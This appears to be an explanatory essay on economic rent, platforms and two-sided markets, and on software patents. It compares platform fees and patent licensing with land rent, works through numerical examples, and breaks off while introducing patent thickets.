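# Software patents and platforms as sources of rent, and whether such positions last in AI

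## Economic rent and the comparison of software with land

Many software companies earn part of their income by charging other firms for access to something they control. The holder of a software patent can demand a licence fee from anyone whose program uses the patented method, and the owner of an app store can keep a share of what outside developers sell there. Critics of the technology industry and some of its investors have compared these companies with landowners. People who make the comparison may be complaining that the companies can grow rich from other people's work, as the owner of an idle field can when a town grows up around it. They may also be predicting that whoever gains such a position first will keep it. Judging either claim requires knowing what kind of income these companies receive, and economists distinguish several kinds that look alike from outside.

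### Rent, quasi-rent and rent-seeking

Economic rent is a payment to the owner of something beyond what it takes to keep that thing in supply. Only part of the monthly rent on a flat is economic rent, because some of it pays for the building and its repairs, and without that money the flat would eventually fall out of use. A bare plot of land will be there whatever the tenant pays, so the whole payment is economic rent. The term also applies beyond land. A programmer who would stay in a job for as little as $100,000 but earns $150,000 receives $50,000 of economic rent.

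Quasi-rent is income that looks like rent once an investment has been made, but without which nobody would have invested. Suppose a company spends $10 million writing a program that then costs $1 million a year to run and brings in $3 million a year. The company would keep the finished program running for any annual revenue above $1 million, so the other $2 million looks like rent. But repaying the outlay takes five years of that income, before any interest. If two in three such projects fail, a successful one has to return about $30 million to cover all three outlays. A firm that seems greatly overpaid in hindsight may therefore have received no more than investors needed to expect when they put in the money.

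The Charles River Bridge between Boston and Charlestown is an example of quasi-rent turning into rent. Its investors built it in 1786 and had fully recovered their costs by the 1820s, but they went on collecting tolls (Feng, 2025). Until the tolls had compensated them for their outlay and risk, the income was quasi-rent. After that, any income above the cost of upkeep was rent.

Monopoly profit is what a seller gains by keeping rivals out and holding the price above the competitive level. It counts as rent under the broad definition, but its cause differs from that of a farmer's rent, as Ricardo's example below shows.

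Rent-seeking is an activity, whereas the other terms refer to kinds of income. It means spending effort to obtain or defend a claim on existing value instead of creating new value. Gordon Tullock described the problem in a 1967 article on tariffs, monopolies and theft. A burglary only transfers money, but burglars put time and tools into it and householders buy locks, and society gets nothing in return. Firms that lobby for a tariff waste resources in the same way. Anne Krueger named the activity in a 1974 study of import licences. Where officials allotted licences according to factory capacity, firms built capacity they did not need. Krueger estimated that rents from government controls in India equalled about 7 percent of national income in 1964.

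A firm can earn rent without seeking it. If customers happen to settle on one company's file format, that company may be able to charge far more than its costs without any lobbying. A high profit is therefore not evidence of lobbying, and critics who call every large platform fee "rent-seeking" need separate evidence for that accusation.

### Ricardo's plots and George's city

David Ricardo, the English economist, gave the classic account of rent in 1817. Suppose three plots of land cost the same to farm and yield 100, 80 and 60 bushels of grain, and 60 bushels just cover the cost, including an ordinary profit for the farmer. Nobody will pay to use the worst plot, but a farmer on the best plot has 40 bushels left over. If the landlord asks for less than 40, a rival farmer will offer more, and if the landlord asks for more than 40, the farmer does better on the worst plot, which is free. Competition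 among farmers therefore pushes the rent to 40 bushels on the best plot and 20 on the second.

Now let the population grow until the price of grain rises and a fourth plot, yielding 50 bushels, becomes worth farming.

| Plot | Harvest (bushels) | Rent with three plots in use | Rent with four plots in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Second | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| Third | 60 | 0 | 10 |
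| Fourth | 50 | not in use | 0 |

Every landlord's rent has gone up by 10 bushels, although no landlord has done anything to raise it, alone or with others. The rents would be the same even if many landlords competed, because a plot's rent measures how much better it is than the worst plot in use. High grain prices cause high rents here, whereas a monopolist causes the high price. British landowners in Ricardo's time also engaged in rent-seeking by backing the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports and so kept poor soil in Britain in cultivation.

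Henry George, a journalist in California, later recalled riding in the hills near Oakland in 1870 and hearing from a passing teamster that a distant pasture was for sale at $1,000 an acre. The price was high because people expected a city there, although the pasture itself had not improved. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), George argued that the surrounding community creates the value of land and the owner collects it. *Does Georgism Work?* (Doucet, 2026) makes the same point: as conditions improve, landowners can charge more for advantages of location that they did not create. George proposed a "single tax" on land value to replace all other taxes (Dobuzinskis, 2020). He would have left buildings and other improvements untaxed, because their owners had paid for them. This exemption makes his argument harder to apply to software, because somebody had to build nearly everything a software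 owner holds.

### The terms for platforms and AI models

A platform, such as Apple's App Store, is a product or service that other firms build on or use to reach customers, under rules its owner sets. A complementor is a firm whose product works with or on someone else's platform, such as the developer of an iPhone game.

A network effect is the rise in a product's value to each user as more people use it or build for it. More phone owners attract more developers, whose apps attract more phone owners. A switching cost is the money, time or data a customer loses by moving to a rival. An office that changes its accounting software, for example, has to convert its records and retrain its staff. Some customers avoid the choice by multihoming, or using several competing platforms at once, such as a driver who keeps two ride-hailing apps open.

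In AI, the product that others build on is often a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that can serve applications from legal search to customer support. Its developer usually sells access through an API, which lets one program use another, and charges by usage. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. A firm can then run the model on its own computers instead of sending each request to the developer.

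### Who compared software with land, and what they meant

American city reformers, many of them influenced by George, were the first to extend his argument to technology, and they meant it literally. *"Land Monopoly" and Twentieth-Century American Utility Policy* (England, 2014) shows that they considered railroads, telegraphs and water power natural monopolies because each depended on finite and unique plots of land. A railroad, for example, might own the only pass through the mountains. Software does not depend on land in this way, since two programs can do the same job without competing for the same plot.

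Later writers therefore needed an analogy, and many chose feudalism. *The Internet of Landlords* (Sadowski, 2020) traces the analogy from Astra Taylor, who wrote of "serfing the Net" in 2009, to Cory Doctorow, who warned in 2015 of a feudalism powered by information technology. The economist Mariana Mazzucato (2019) argued in a newspaper column, *Preventing Digital Feudalism*, that platform companies had exploited technologies the public sector first developed, and that their market position let them extract "massive rents" from consumers and workers.

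Others discuss land and technology firms together without claiming that they work alike. The Economist (2018) named urban land and the digital economy as the two areas where liberals should next attack monopoly power. In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that the United States tax large firms and the unimproved value of land, and pay every citizen a dividend from the revenue. According to Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism*, he reasoned that if AI automated most jobs, wealth would come increasingly from owning capital. Investors also make the comparison, and Capital Gains' *Platforms as Virtual Real Estate* likens a mature platform to someone who owns all the land in an area.

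Sadowski regards platforms as a normal product of capitalism and rejects the feudal picture of them as a relapse into something older. He compares a platform's owner to the owner of a shopping mall, who pays for the building, brings shops and visitors together, and takes a cut in money or in data about the visitors. He extends the idea to objects that people have bought. A farmer who spends $100,000 on a tractor owns the metal and the rubber, but the manufacturer only licenses the software that runs it, and can use the licence to keep independent mechanics out.

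Sadowski follows a tradition from Ricardo through Marx that sorts rents by their source. One type comes from a natural advantage such as fertile soil. Another comes from money the owner has invested in the property. A third, "absolute rent", comes from monopoly conditions that owners create and enforce. He argues that platforms collect rent from investment and aim for absolute rent.

This is a large concession, because income from investing in a property is quasi-rent, at least until the investment has paid for itself, and George would not have taxed the mall. Sadowski calls it rent because he defines a rentier as anyone who draws income from controlling access to an asset, whatever the asset cost to make. Platform owners are clearly rentiers by that definition, but it doesn't establish whether they are overpaid, and he allows that rent is only part of their income.

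Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University who advised President Biden on competition policy, draws a looser comparison. In *The Age of Extraction* (2025), he defines a platform as any space or structure that brings groups together and makes it cheaper for them to deal with one another, including the Greek agora and the Middle Eastern bazaar. He writes that platform power has "some similarity" to land ownership but is distinct because it lies in hosting and speeding up other people's activity. His central term is extraction, which he defined in a Columbia Magazine interview, *How Corporations Trap Us Inside ‘Convenience Cocoons’*, as the power to take more than people would pay in a competitive market.

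Wu's definition of extraction describes monopoly profit. Ricardo's landlords extract nothing by this test, because competing farmers would offer exactly 40 bushels for the best plot. George would object to a platform charging even a competitive price for advantages that the community created, while Wu would object only to charges above that price. Wu's claim is easier to check, because it implies that fees should fall where sellers have alternatives. His evidence is narrow, however. A review in Washington Monthly (2025) criticized his book for basing its case for platform extraction mostly on Amazon and leaving out Apple's commissions, Google's advertising fees and Uber's share of fares.

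Wu uses the comparison with land most when he discusses remedies. On the podcast Keen On America, he traced Denmark's prosperous middle class to land reform in the early nineteenth century and pointed to South Korea and Taiwan, which gave land to peasants after the Second World War. He wants a similarly broad distribution of economic power today. The analogy is weaker here because a network is harder to divide than land. Half a field yields roughly half the crop, but if a government split a network into two unconnected parts, each might be worth much less than half as much to its users. Avoiding that loss would require rules that keep the parts connected.

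### Two claims inside the comparison

Most of these writers assert that the owner collects value made by others, but they disagree about who the others are. For George they are the neighbours, for Mazzucato they include the taxpayers who funded the original research, and for Sadowski they are the users and traders whose activity a platform records and takes a cut from. Testing the claim means separating what the owner built from what everyone else contributed, which is hard even for physical goods. In a 2018 thread reproduced in the Henry George School of Social Science's *What's New in Economics*, the economist Noah Smith read "land" in George's argument as standing for "all the things that humans merely seize and divide up among themselves". He added that standard economics has no easy way to separate nature's contribution from the product of human effort. The owner's engineering and the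 users' presence are just as thoroughly mixed in a platform.

The comparison also implies that arriving first secures the position. This is almost self-evident for land, because nobody can make a second plot on the same corner and a freehold title does not expire. A patent gives similar protection for a limited term. But a rival can write a program that does the same job, so a platform's hold has to come from something other than its code. In Turner Lee and Wu's *‘The Age of Extraction’* (2025), Wu attributes it to the platform's users. Once everyone buys and sells in one place, he says, it becomes very hard to go elsewhere, because buyers and sellers each stay for the other. *The Platform Property Paradox* (Guggenberger, 2026) puts more emphasis on how the law designs property rights. On either account, a platform's position depends on things that can change, unlike the location of a plot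 of land.

Owners can arrive first and collect value that others created, yet still lose their position. The owners of the Charles River Bridge collected tolls on traffic that two growing towns had created, as Henry George would have said. In 1828 Massachusetts chartered a second bridge close by, which later became free to cross, and in 1837 the US Supreme Court refused to protect the first company.

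Timing also determines who keeps the gain. Someone who buys a city lot today pays a price that already includes the rents buyers expect, so they earn only an ordinary return. Whoever owned the lot before the city grew keeps the windfall. The same is true of shares in a platform bought after its success was obvious. A platform can therefore earn rent even when today's shareholders receive only a modest return.

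Tim Wu, a strong critic of extraction by platforms, makes no firm prediction about who will hold the rent-earning position. He told Boardroom in *Tim Wu on ‘The Age of Extraction’* that today's platform companies are experienced at fighting off challengers, but that AI could still replace them.

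## How value gathers around a platform and how its owner charges for it

### Why firms cluster

Tim Wu explains that buyers and sellers each stay on a platform because the other is there, and the same reasoning applies to cities. Only 1.9 percent of land in the United States was built on or paved in 1992, yet almost all recent development was within a kilometre of earlier development. *Micro-foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies* (Duranton and Puga, 2003) uses these figures to argue that natural advantages cannot explain where people build. The site of Chicago, for instance, is much like other stretches of the Lake Michigan shore that have far fewer buildings.

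Economists sort the benefits of clustering into sharing, matching and learning. Sharing lets 1,000 people pay for an ice rink together, when none of them could build a thousandth of one for private use. Matching is easier in a city because a firm that needs an unusual skill has more workers to choose from, and people learn by picking up techniques from others nearby. Puga (2009), in *The magnitude and causes of agglomeration economies*, reports that firms and workers are substantially more productive in large, dense cities, although economists understand learning less well than the other two causes.

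Platforms offer benefits similar to those of cities. *Invisible Engines* (Evans, Hagiu and Schmalensee, 2006) explains that an operating system supplies features that each application would otherwise have to include for itself. A marketplace matches buyers with sellers they would never have found, and customer reviews let buyers learn from one another. A newcomer to a platform or a city makes it more useful to the people already there, usually without being paid for it. In a city, much of that benefit ends up in the price of land.

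### The Henry George theorem

According to the Henry George theorem, which economists worked out in the 1970s, total land rent in a city of the best possible size equals the cost of the shared facility that drew people there. In such a city, a tax that took all the land rent would exactly pay for the facility, and no other tax would be needed. Arnott and Stiglitz (1979), in *Aggregate Land Rents, Expenditure on Public Goods, and Optimal City Size*, showed how generally this holds.

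In the simplest model, the residents of a round town live on identical plots and travel to a facility at the centre. As the town grows, more people share the cost of the facility, but newcomers live farther out. Suppose the facility costs $5 million a year, and the average resident's yearly travel cost, in dollars, is 10 times the square root of the population.

| Residents | Travel cost per resident | Facility cost per resident | Sum per resident | Total land rent |
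|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | $800 | $781 | $1,581 | $2.56 million |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $1,500 | $5 million |
| 14,400 | $1,200 | $347 | $1,547 | $8.64 million |

The best size is 10,000 residents, where the sum per resident is lowest. At that size, someone at the edge of town spends $1,500 a year on travel and pays nothing for land. Someone beside the facility has no travel costs, so competing tenants bid the rent there up to $1,500. Each resident's rent and travel add up to $1,500, and since travel averages $1,000, rent must average $500. Total rent from the 10,000 residents is therefore $5 million, which equals the cost of the facility.

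Total rent matches the facility's cost because the town is the right size. A town should grow until adding one more resident costs as much as the average resident does. The newcomer settles at the edge and adds $1,500 of travel, while the average resident costs $1,000 in travel plus a share of the facility, so at the right size that share is $500. Rent and travel also add up to $1,500 for everyone, so the average rent is $500 too. Rent falls short of the facility's cost in a town that is too small and exceeds it in one that is too large.

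Arnott and Stiglitz attach three conditions. The economy must be large enough that few people are left over once towns of the best size are full. Land must be worth the same all along a city's boundary, which gives a clear baseline for measuring rent. People must also be spread efficiently among cities. *The Henry George Theorem in a second-best world* (2010) shows that rent and facility costs need not match where prices are distorted.

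It is hard to spread people efficiently across cities because nobody wants to move first. Suppose one city holds enough people for two good ones. Everyone might be better off if half of them moved to an empty site, but a person who moved there alone would find nothing. Duranton and Puga describe a similar failure, in which everyone would prefer three cities of the best size to two that are 50% larger, but no individual can found the third.

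### The owner of a whole town

A developer that owns an entire site can solve this problem by building the facility first, bringing in many residents at once and recovering the cost through rents. According to *Local Public Goods*, a competitive developer will provide the right amount of the facility if there are very many cities, and free entry will drive developers' profits to zero. The developer has to offer residents as much as they could get elsewhere, so it cannot keep the benefit of their gathering for itself.

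Even a landlord who cares only about money may have reason to spend rents on the town. Vickrey (1977), in *The City as a Firm*, argued that full efficiency requires cities to spend their land rents on subsidising activities that get cheaper per user as they grow. He added that a city's landlords will gain from such subsidies in the long run even when other cities don't provide them, and even if the rents don't cover all the subsidies needed at first.

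A platform owner is more like this developer than like the owner of George's idle pasture. It pays for software, payment systems and customer support, usually loses money until users arrive, and later charges the firms that join. Part of the fee is therefore quasi-rent. But only competition among many towns for the same residents keeps developers from earning more than their costs. If sellers have only one or two suitable platforms to choose from, the owner may collect far more than it spent.

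### What an owner can charge a seller

Suppose a seller takes in $2 from each buyer on a platform, has costs of $300 and could earn $500 doing something else. With 1,000 buyers, the seller takes in $2,000, so the owner can charge at most $2,000 − $300 − $500 = $1,200 before the seller does better elsewhere. With 2,000 buyers, the maximum fee is $3,200. Doubling the number of buyers more than doubles the maximum fee because the seller's costs and alternative earnings stay the same.

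Now suppose a free rival opens with 1,500 buyers, and the seller can join only one platform. After costs, the seller would keep $2,700 on the rival and $3,700 on the larger platform before any fee, so the larger platform's owner can charge at most $1,000. Ricardo's method gives the same answer, because the larger platform has 500 more buyers than the free alternative and each is worth $2 to the seller.

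### When sellers join both platforms and buyers join one

The free rival limits the fee only because the seller has to choose one platform. Suppose the seller can join both platforms (multihome), joining each one takes a separate $300 in costs and $500 worth of time, and each buyer uses only one platform. The seller will join the free rival and can still gain up to $3,200 by also joining the larger platform, because its 2,000 buyers shop nowhere else. The highest fee the larger platform can charge is therefore the same as before the rival opened.

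The economist Mark Armstrong analysed this situation, known as a competitive bottleneck, in *Competition in two-sided markets* (2005). Platforms compete for buyers, who will pick only one, but each platform then has a monopoly over access to the buyers it has won. Sellers therefore pay high fees, and competition for buyers leads platforms to pass much of that money on to buyers through low prices or free service.

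The owner's power weakens if buyers also use other platforms. If 1,200 of the 2,000 buyers also shop on the free rival, joining the larger platform brings the seller only 800 new customers, and the most the owner can charge falls to $800. Rochet and Tirole found a similar pattern in payment cards (*Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, 2002). American Express had traditionally charged merchants much more than Visa and MasterCard did. The gap narrowed in the 1990s as more American Express cardholders got a second card, because merchants could then refuse American Express with less risk of losing the sale.

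Multihoming does not always raise sellers' fees, however. Belleflamme and Peitz (2018), in *Platform Competition*, compared two matched platforms when sellers must choose one and when they can join both. Their formulas for the fee are:

- Sellers must choose: *c* + *t* − *b*
- Sellers can join both: (*v* + *c*)/2 + (*s* − *b*)/4

Here *c* is the cost of serving a seller, *t* measures how strongly sellers prefer one platform to the other, and *b* is what a buyer gains if every seller is present. A seller gains *s* from reaching every buyer and *v* from the platform's other services. If *c* = 0, *t* = 10, *b* = 2, *s* = 6 and *v* = 11, sellers pay 8 when they must choose one platform and 6.5 when they can join both. If *v* rises to 15, they still pay 8 when they must choose, but 8.5 when they can join both.

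The fee can fall because a platform no longer has to lure sellers away from a rival. It only has to persuade those who would otherwise not join, and a price cut may bring in more of them. But *s* appears only in the second formula, so a bottleneck platform can charge sellers more merely because buyers have become more valuable to them, while platforms that compete for sellers cannot.

A bottleneck platform need not earn most of its revenue from sellers. Makers of personal computer operating systems have generally given developers cheap or free access and earned their profits from users, even though most users rely on one system and most developers write for several. Evans and Schmalensee, who had both consulted for Microsoft in antitrust cases, offered this as evidence against the bottleneck theory. Belleflamme and Peitz replied that it fits the theory, because a platform with a monopoly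 over access to its users may still find a low developer fee most profitable.

### Why one side often pays nothing

A platform can profit from serving buyers at a loss. Suppose 100 sellers each pay the highest fee they will accept, and one more buyer is worth $2 to each of them. The owner can then collect another $200 in fees, so it gains if it spends less than $200 to attract that buyer. It might charge buyers nothing or even pay them to join. *The Industrial Organization of Markets with Two-Sided Platforms* describes pricing below cost for one group as widespread in platform industries, though not universal.

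Rochet and Tirole define a two-sided market as one in which the number of transactions depends on how the platform divides its charge between the two sides, as well as on the total charge. For example, if a card network charges $3 per purchase and merchants pay all of it, perhaps 90 percent of shoppers and 80 percent of merchants will use the card, so the network can handle 72 percent of possible purchases. If each side pays $1.50, the figures might be 60 percent of shoppers and 90 percent of merchants, or 54 percent of purchases. The network earns $3 per purchase either way, but it handles a third more purchases when merchants pay the full charge. The best division is the one at which shifting another cent to either side would not add purchases.

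Rochet and Tirole's case studies suggest that the side of a platform that needs more persuading gets the better deal. Video-game console makers have sold consoles at a loss and collected royalties from game developers. Credit-card networks courted shoppers and charged merchants, but American networks for online debit cards did the reverse, because shoppers already carried bank cards that would work, whereas merchants had to buy keypads for entering PINs. Rochet and Tirole call this evidence "casual empiricism" and leave statistical tests to others.

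These subsidies make the owner's rent harder to estimate. A platform that is free to users may still earn rent from sellers, and one that charges sellers heavily may have spent the money on attracting users. An estimate therefore has to include income and costs from both sides.

### Low fees now, higher fees later

Owners also choose when to collect fees. Byrne Hobart, who wrote the Capital Gains essay on platforms as real estate, argues that an owner should maximise the present value of all future fees instead of this year's income. Present value is what future income is worth today, given the return investors could earn elsewhere. If income grows at a steady rate forever, its present value is next year's income divided by (*r* − *g*), where *r* is the return investors require and *g* is the growth rate.

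Suppose a platform will collect $100 million next year, its income grows by 3 percent a year and investors require a total return of 8 percent a year. The platform is worth 100/(0.08 − 0.03), or $2,000 million. If lower fees reduce next year's income to $90 million but raise growth to 4 percent, it is worth 90/(0.08 − 0.04), or $2,250 million. With 4 percent growth, next year's income could fall as low as $80 million and the platform would still be worth $2,000 million. This agrees with Hobart's rule that giving up one percentage point of return for one point of growth leaves the value unchanged, since income falls from 5 percent of $2,000 million to 4 percent while growth rises from 3 percent to 4 percent.

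The calculation depends heavily on how long the platform keeps its position. If growth stays faster for ten years and then returns to 3 percent, the platform with lower fees is worth about $1,940 million, less than if the owner had never cut them. The cut is worthwhile only if the faster growth lasts about sixteen years or more. An owner who expects a strong rival within a few years therefore has reason to charge more now.

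Fu (2025) tentatively extends the Henry George theorem, concluding that the present value of a city's land rents equals the present value of spending on its shared facilities. A developer could then lose money for years, collect high rents later and still only break even. By the same reasoning, a mature platform's high fees are weak evidence of economic rent unless one also counts its early losses.

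An owner has reason to raise fees once lower ones stop producing growth, for example because most potential users have already joined. It can also charge sellers more once they have invested in the platform. If the $300 in the earlier example was a one-time expense of adapting products to the platform, a seller with access to 1,000 buyers would accept a fee of up to $1,200 before spending that money and up to $1,500 afterward. Economists use the term hold-up for demanding more from someone after they have made an investment they cannot easily undo. Sellers who expect this may refuse to join, so an owner that wants to grow has to convince them that it will not raise fees too far.

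Hobart expects owners to keep fees low enough that firms will bet their business on the platform, then let fees rise until those firms "can't afford to leave". In advertising, this can happen without an announced increase because advertisers bid against one another for the same audience, as Ricardo's farmers did for the best plot. This requires an audience that is large or valuable enough. By his figures, Meta earned about $52.80 per daily user in the year to mid-2025, and Snapchat about $12.40. Hobart holds shares in Meta and Google.

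### Why platform owners make other products cheap

Owners can also earn more by lowering the price of things people use alongside their product. Suppose customers will pay $1,000 for a computer with an operating system. If the machine costs $900, the operating system can sell for at most $100. If competition among manufacturers lowers the machine's price to $600, the operating system can sell for up to $400.

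Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager, summarised the strategy in 2002: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." A complement is a product people usually buy with another, and commoditising it means getting so many firms to offer the same thing that its price falls close to cost. *Laws of Tech*, an essay on the strategy, recounts how Microsoft avoided giving IBM an exclusive licence to its operating system. Other manufacturers could then license the same system and compete with IBM, which made computers cheaper and increased demand for Microsoft's software. Netscape gave its browser away in the hope of selling more server software.

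Spolsky inferred many of these motives from outside the companies, and the strategy is easier to recognise after it has worked. Firms can also get it wrong, as Sun Microsystems did when it sold hardware but promoted Java, which let a program run on any maker's machine and so made Sun's own machines easier to replace.

Customers can gain from the strategy because a complement becomes cheaper. Unlike a firm that lobbies for a tariff, an owner that pays for free software creates something useful, even if it does so to collect more elsewhere. Problems may arise if the owner later changes the terms. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, released its core rules under an open licence in 2000, and other companies built products on them. When it introduced a new licence in 2022, a group of publishers prepared a replacement and threatened to abandon the game's original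 content. Their threat to leave together was credible even though they had invested in the rules, and the company backed down.

### Where the comparison with land may fail

Anyone with enough money can build another platform, but the supply of land in a city centre is fixed. A new platform does start out empty, like a new city, and a seller who joins one with no buyers loses the $300 it costs to set up there. But entrants can pay people to come. Rochet and Tirole counted four leading console makers in about thirty years: Atari, Nintendo, Sega and then Sony, which attracted developers with cheaper and easier tools. The leader's fee therefore depends on how much it would cost a rival to attract a comparable set of users, and that cost can change much faster than the supply of central land.

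A deeper problem for the analogy is that online, one shop is about as easy to visit as another. In Arnott and Stiglitz's town, all land rent comes from saving on travel, so if travel were free, every plot would be equally good and no one would pay rent. Some online positions are still scarce, though. Only one seller can appear at the top of a list of search results, and sellers will pay for that place because shoppers rarely look at everything.

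Because users don't have to travel to a platform, distance also doesn't limit its size. Arnott and Stiglitz note that without travel costs or crowding, the best size for a community sharing a facility would be infinite. Spam and poor-quality sellers do crowd a platform, but they may not stop it from serving a whole country. There may then be no room for many rival platforms to hold down owners' profits, as competition among towns holds down developers' profits. Without that competition, the Henry George theorem does not guarantee that fees will match costs.

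George's exemption for buildings would cover whatever part of a platform's value its owner created, but no one can tell from the fee how large that part is. If a marketplace grows from 1,000 to 2,000 buyers, the highest fee in the example rises by $2,000 whether the owner won the new buyers with better software or they came because their friends were there.

Code is easy to copy, unlike a deed to land, but a marketplace's owner can keep charging the same amount even after a rival reproduces its software perfectly. The rival still has none of the marketplace's buyers, and Guggenberger argues that legal rights similar to property let the owner shut others out of the network.

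Cheaper code may even make the network more valuable. If better programming tools cut the seller's costs from $300 to $100, the highest fee the owner can charge with 1,000 buyers rises from $1,200 to $1,400. But if the same tools also help the seller open a profitable shop of its own, raising its alternative income from $500 to $900, the highest fee falls to $1,000. It would fall further if cheaper code helped rival platforms win buyers. The effect depends on whether the cost of code was what kept sellers from leaving. The same question bears on the fall in software shares in 2026.

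Copying is a greater threat to a company whose product has no network. Evans and colleagues note that most software businesses therefore distribute programs in a form people can hardly read, and rely on copyright and patents. Copyright can stop a rival from copying the program itself, and a patent can stop it from writing a new program that uses the same method.

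## How software patents let their holders charge others

A software patent covers a method, so a programmer can infringe it without copying anything or knowing the patent exists. Patent holders can therefore demand money from companies they have never dealt with.

### What a patent claim covers

An American patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for 20 years from the application date. The applicant has to convince the patent office that the invention is new, useful, not obvious and of a kind that can be patented. The application must also describe the invention well enough for others to make it, although *The Patent Holder's Dilemma*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that software applicants don't have to disclose source code.

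A patent's description sets out a problem and at least one way of solving it. Numbered claims then define what others may not do without permission. *On the Complex Economics of Patent Scope* (Merges and Nelson, 1990) compares these claims to the metes and bounds in a land deed, which mark where a property ends.

A product infringes a patent claim if it has every element listed in the claim. Suppose a claim covers a touch screen that measures the angle of a finger's movement and scrolls only vertically when the angle is steep. A phone that does both infringes, even if its maker has added other features. A phone that never measures the angle probably doesn't infringe, though courts sometimes extend a claim to close substitutes.

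Patent claims usually cover more than the inventor has built. King Gillette claimed any detachable razor blade so thin that it needed outside support to keep its edge rigid. A rival argued that Gillette's patent had not described every possible blade, including the rival's own, but the court upheld the claim. Without some breadth, imitators could avoid a patent by making a trivial change. Breadth can be greater in software, where a claim may describe a result that many different programs could produce. One of Apple's touch-screen patents has more than 350 pages and 293 drawings but no code, according to *Software Patents and/or Software Development* (Seltzer, 2013). Anyone who wanted the feature would still have to write the program, and might then need Apple's permission to sell it.

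### Licences, lawsuits and sales

A patent holder can exclude competitors from using its invention or license them to use it for a fee. The most a company will pay for a licence depends on its alternatives. If it can redesign its product for $200,000 to avoid the claim, it has no reason to pay more than that. If it goes to court instead, it will normally have to pay its own lawyers in the United States, even if it wins. Seltzer estimated that patent litigation cost nearly half a million dollars before trial, so a company that is certain it would win may still save money by paying a demand for $50,000.

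A patent assertion entity, which critics call a "patent troll", earns money by enforcing patents and sells no product that uses them. It can send similar demands to hundreds of companies, which cannot threaten to sue it for infringement in return because it makes nothing that could infringe. In 2011 Lodsys, a Texas company with no known products, demanded payment from developers whose apps let users make purchases. Lodsys acknowledged that Apple, Google and Microsoft had licences but argued that these did not cover outside developers.

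If the parties don't settle, a court can award damages for past infringement and issue an injunction, an order to stop selling the product. A jury awarded Eolas $520 million, or $1.47 for each copy of Windows sold, after finding that Microsoft had infringed its patent on a method of displaying browser plug-ins. An appeals court ordered a new trial on whether the patent was valid, and the companies settled in 2007.

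Owners can also sell their patents, at prices that vary widely. At an auction in April 2006, 31 of 78 lots sold for a total of $8.4 million, or about $270,000 a lot. Five years later, a group that included Apple and Microsoft paid $4.5 billion for the patents of Nortel, a bankrupt telecommunications company, or about $700,000 a patent. The purchase did not include any of Nortel's staff or know-how. But 97 percent of patents generate no royalties, according to an estimate cited in Communications of the ACM.

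### Patents as mining claims

The usual defence of patents is that inventors need a way to recover their costs. On that view, much of a royalty is quasi-rent. *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* (Kitch, 1977) added a defence based on the rules for mining on public land in the American West. Under those rules, a prospector who found minerals at the surface could stake and file a claim and gain the exclusive right to develop it.

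Patents closely resemble mining claims. An inventor does not have to show that an invention will sell, just as a prospector did not have to show that the minerals were worth extracting. Both systems give the right to whoever is first, however hard the runner-up worked. Prospectors had to mark the limits of their claims, as inventors do in words, and owners can sell either kind of right.

Kitch thought that early ownership of an idea would prevent waste. Unlike fishing boats working the same water, companies can investigate an idea and fail without others seeing, so the next company may repeat the failure. If one firm owns the idea, others will usually make an arrangement with it before investing, and it can share information and steer them away from duplicate work. The owner can also spend money on development without fearing that an imitator will take the results. For example, Chester Carlson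 could patent xerography, the process behind the photocopier, when it made only poor copies. Kitch dates the first patentable version to 1937 and the first commercial product to 1950.

Merges and Nelson replied that a mine was a poor model for research. Minerals are already in the ground, but nobody knows what inventions a new field will yield, and experts disagree about where to look, so the way to find out is to let many people try. A patent owner with no rivals may pursue the improvements it understands and neglect the others. It could in principle license more adventurous firms, but Merges and Nelson found no case in which the holder of a broad patent had successfully coordinated other companies' research through licensing.

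Their main evidence is historical. After a court upheld Thomas Edison's basic light-bulb patent in 1891, his company obtained injunctions that shut down several competitors. Its market share rose from 40 to 75 percent, and the number of new firms entering the industry fell from 26 in 1892 to 8 in 1894, when the patent expired. Improvements to the bulb also slowed. In arc lighting, where a court refused to let one company's patent block a rival design, nearly fifty firms were making equipment at one time.

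Merges and Nelson's examples undermine Kitch's assumption that an owner will use its control to organise development, though they acknowledged that a handful of industries can't settle the question. It is hard to know how fast light bulbs would have improved without the patent. The examples also point to a difference from mining, where a prospector had to work a claim to keep it. An American patent holder can leave an invention unused for the patent's whole term.

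Seltzer thinks the mining comparison fits software especially badly. Finding a patentable idea rarely holds up a software project. Most of the work is building the program, finding its bugs and adapting it to what users want. Someone can patent many ideas before doing any of this work, then charge the companies that do it.

### Boundaries that are hard to find

In their book *Patent Failure* (2008), Meurer and the economist James Bessen argued that software companies often cannot tell where other people's rights begin. Meurer later argued in *Current Issues in Patent Law and Policy* that patents are not enough like property. He gave the example of an office tower, whose developer can hire a surveyor and look up the deeds to avoid building on a neighbour's plot. He also wrote that most defendants in patent cases developed their technology independently.

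Software patent claims often describe what a program does, in words whose meaning can shift, whereas a chemist can define a compound by its structure. An inventor named Freeny patented a shop kiosk that received music over a communications line and recorded it at the "point of sale location". In the early 1980s that phrase probably meant somewhere near the cash register. By 2000, people could read it as including the bedroom of someone shopping on a home computer, and on that reading the patent would have covered a large part of internet commerce.

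Legal records support the argument that the boundaries of software patents are especially unclear. Bessen (2012), in *Limits of Property*, estimated that 4.6 percent of software patents end up in a lawsuit, compared with 1.1 percent of chemical patents. Parties also appealed rulings on the meaning of claims 2.2 times as often for software patents as for patents in general, and 6.7 times as often for patents on business methods, such as a way of organising online sales. *Fuzzy Software Patent Boundaries and High Claim Construction Reversal Rates* reports that the appeals court was more likely to find errors in lower courts' readings of software patents. If judges disagree about what a claim means, a small company is unlikely to be able to work it out in advance.

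Courts may have made this problem worse. In Research on Innovation's *What's wrong with software patents?* (2008), Bessen and Meurer report that in the 1980s, people sued over software patents about as often as over other patents. Courts were stricter then about which software could qualify. Later decisions allowed broad claims without a flowchart or a detailed account of how the program worked.

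### What a patent thicket costs

A patent thicket is a set of overlapping patents, held by different owners, that a single product may infringe. Together, these owners can charge more than a single monopolist would. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot explained why in 1838, using the example of copper and zinc makers who sold to brass producers. The Berkeley economist Carl Shapiro applied Cournot's analysis to patents in 2001.

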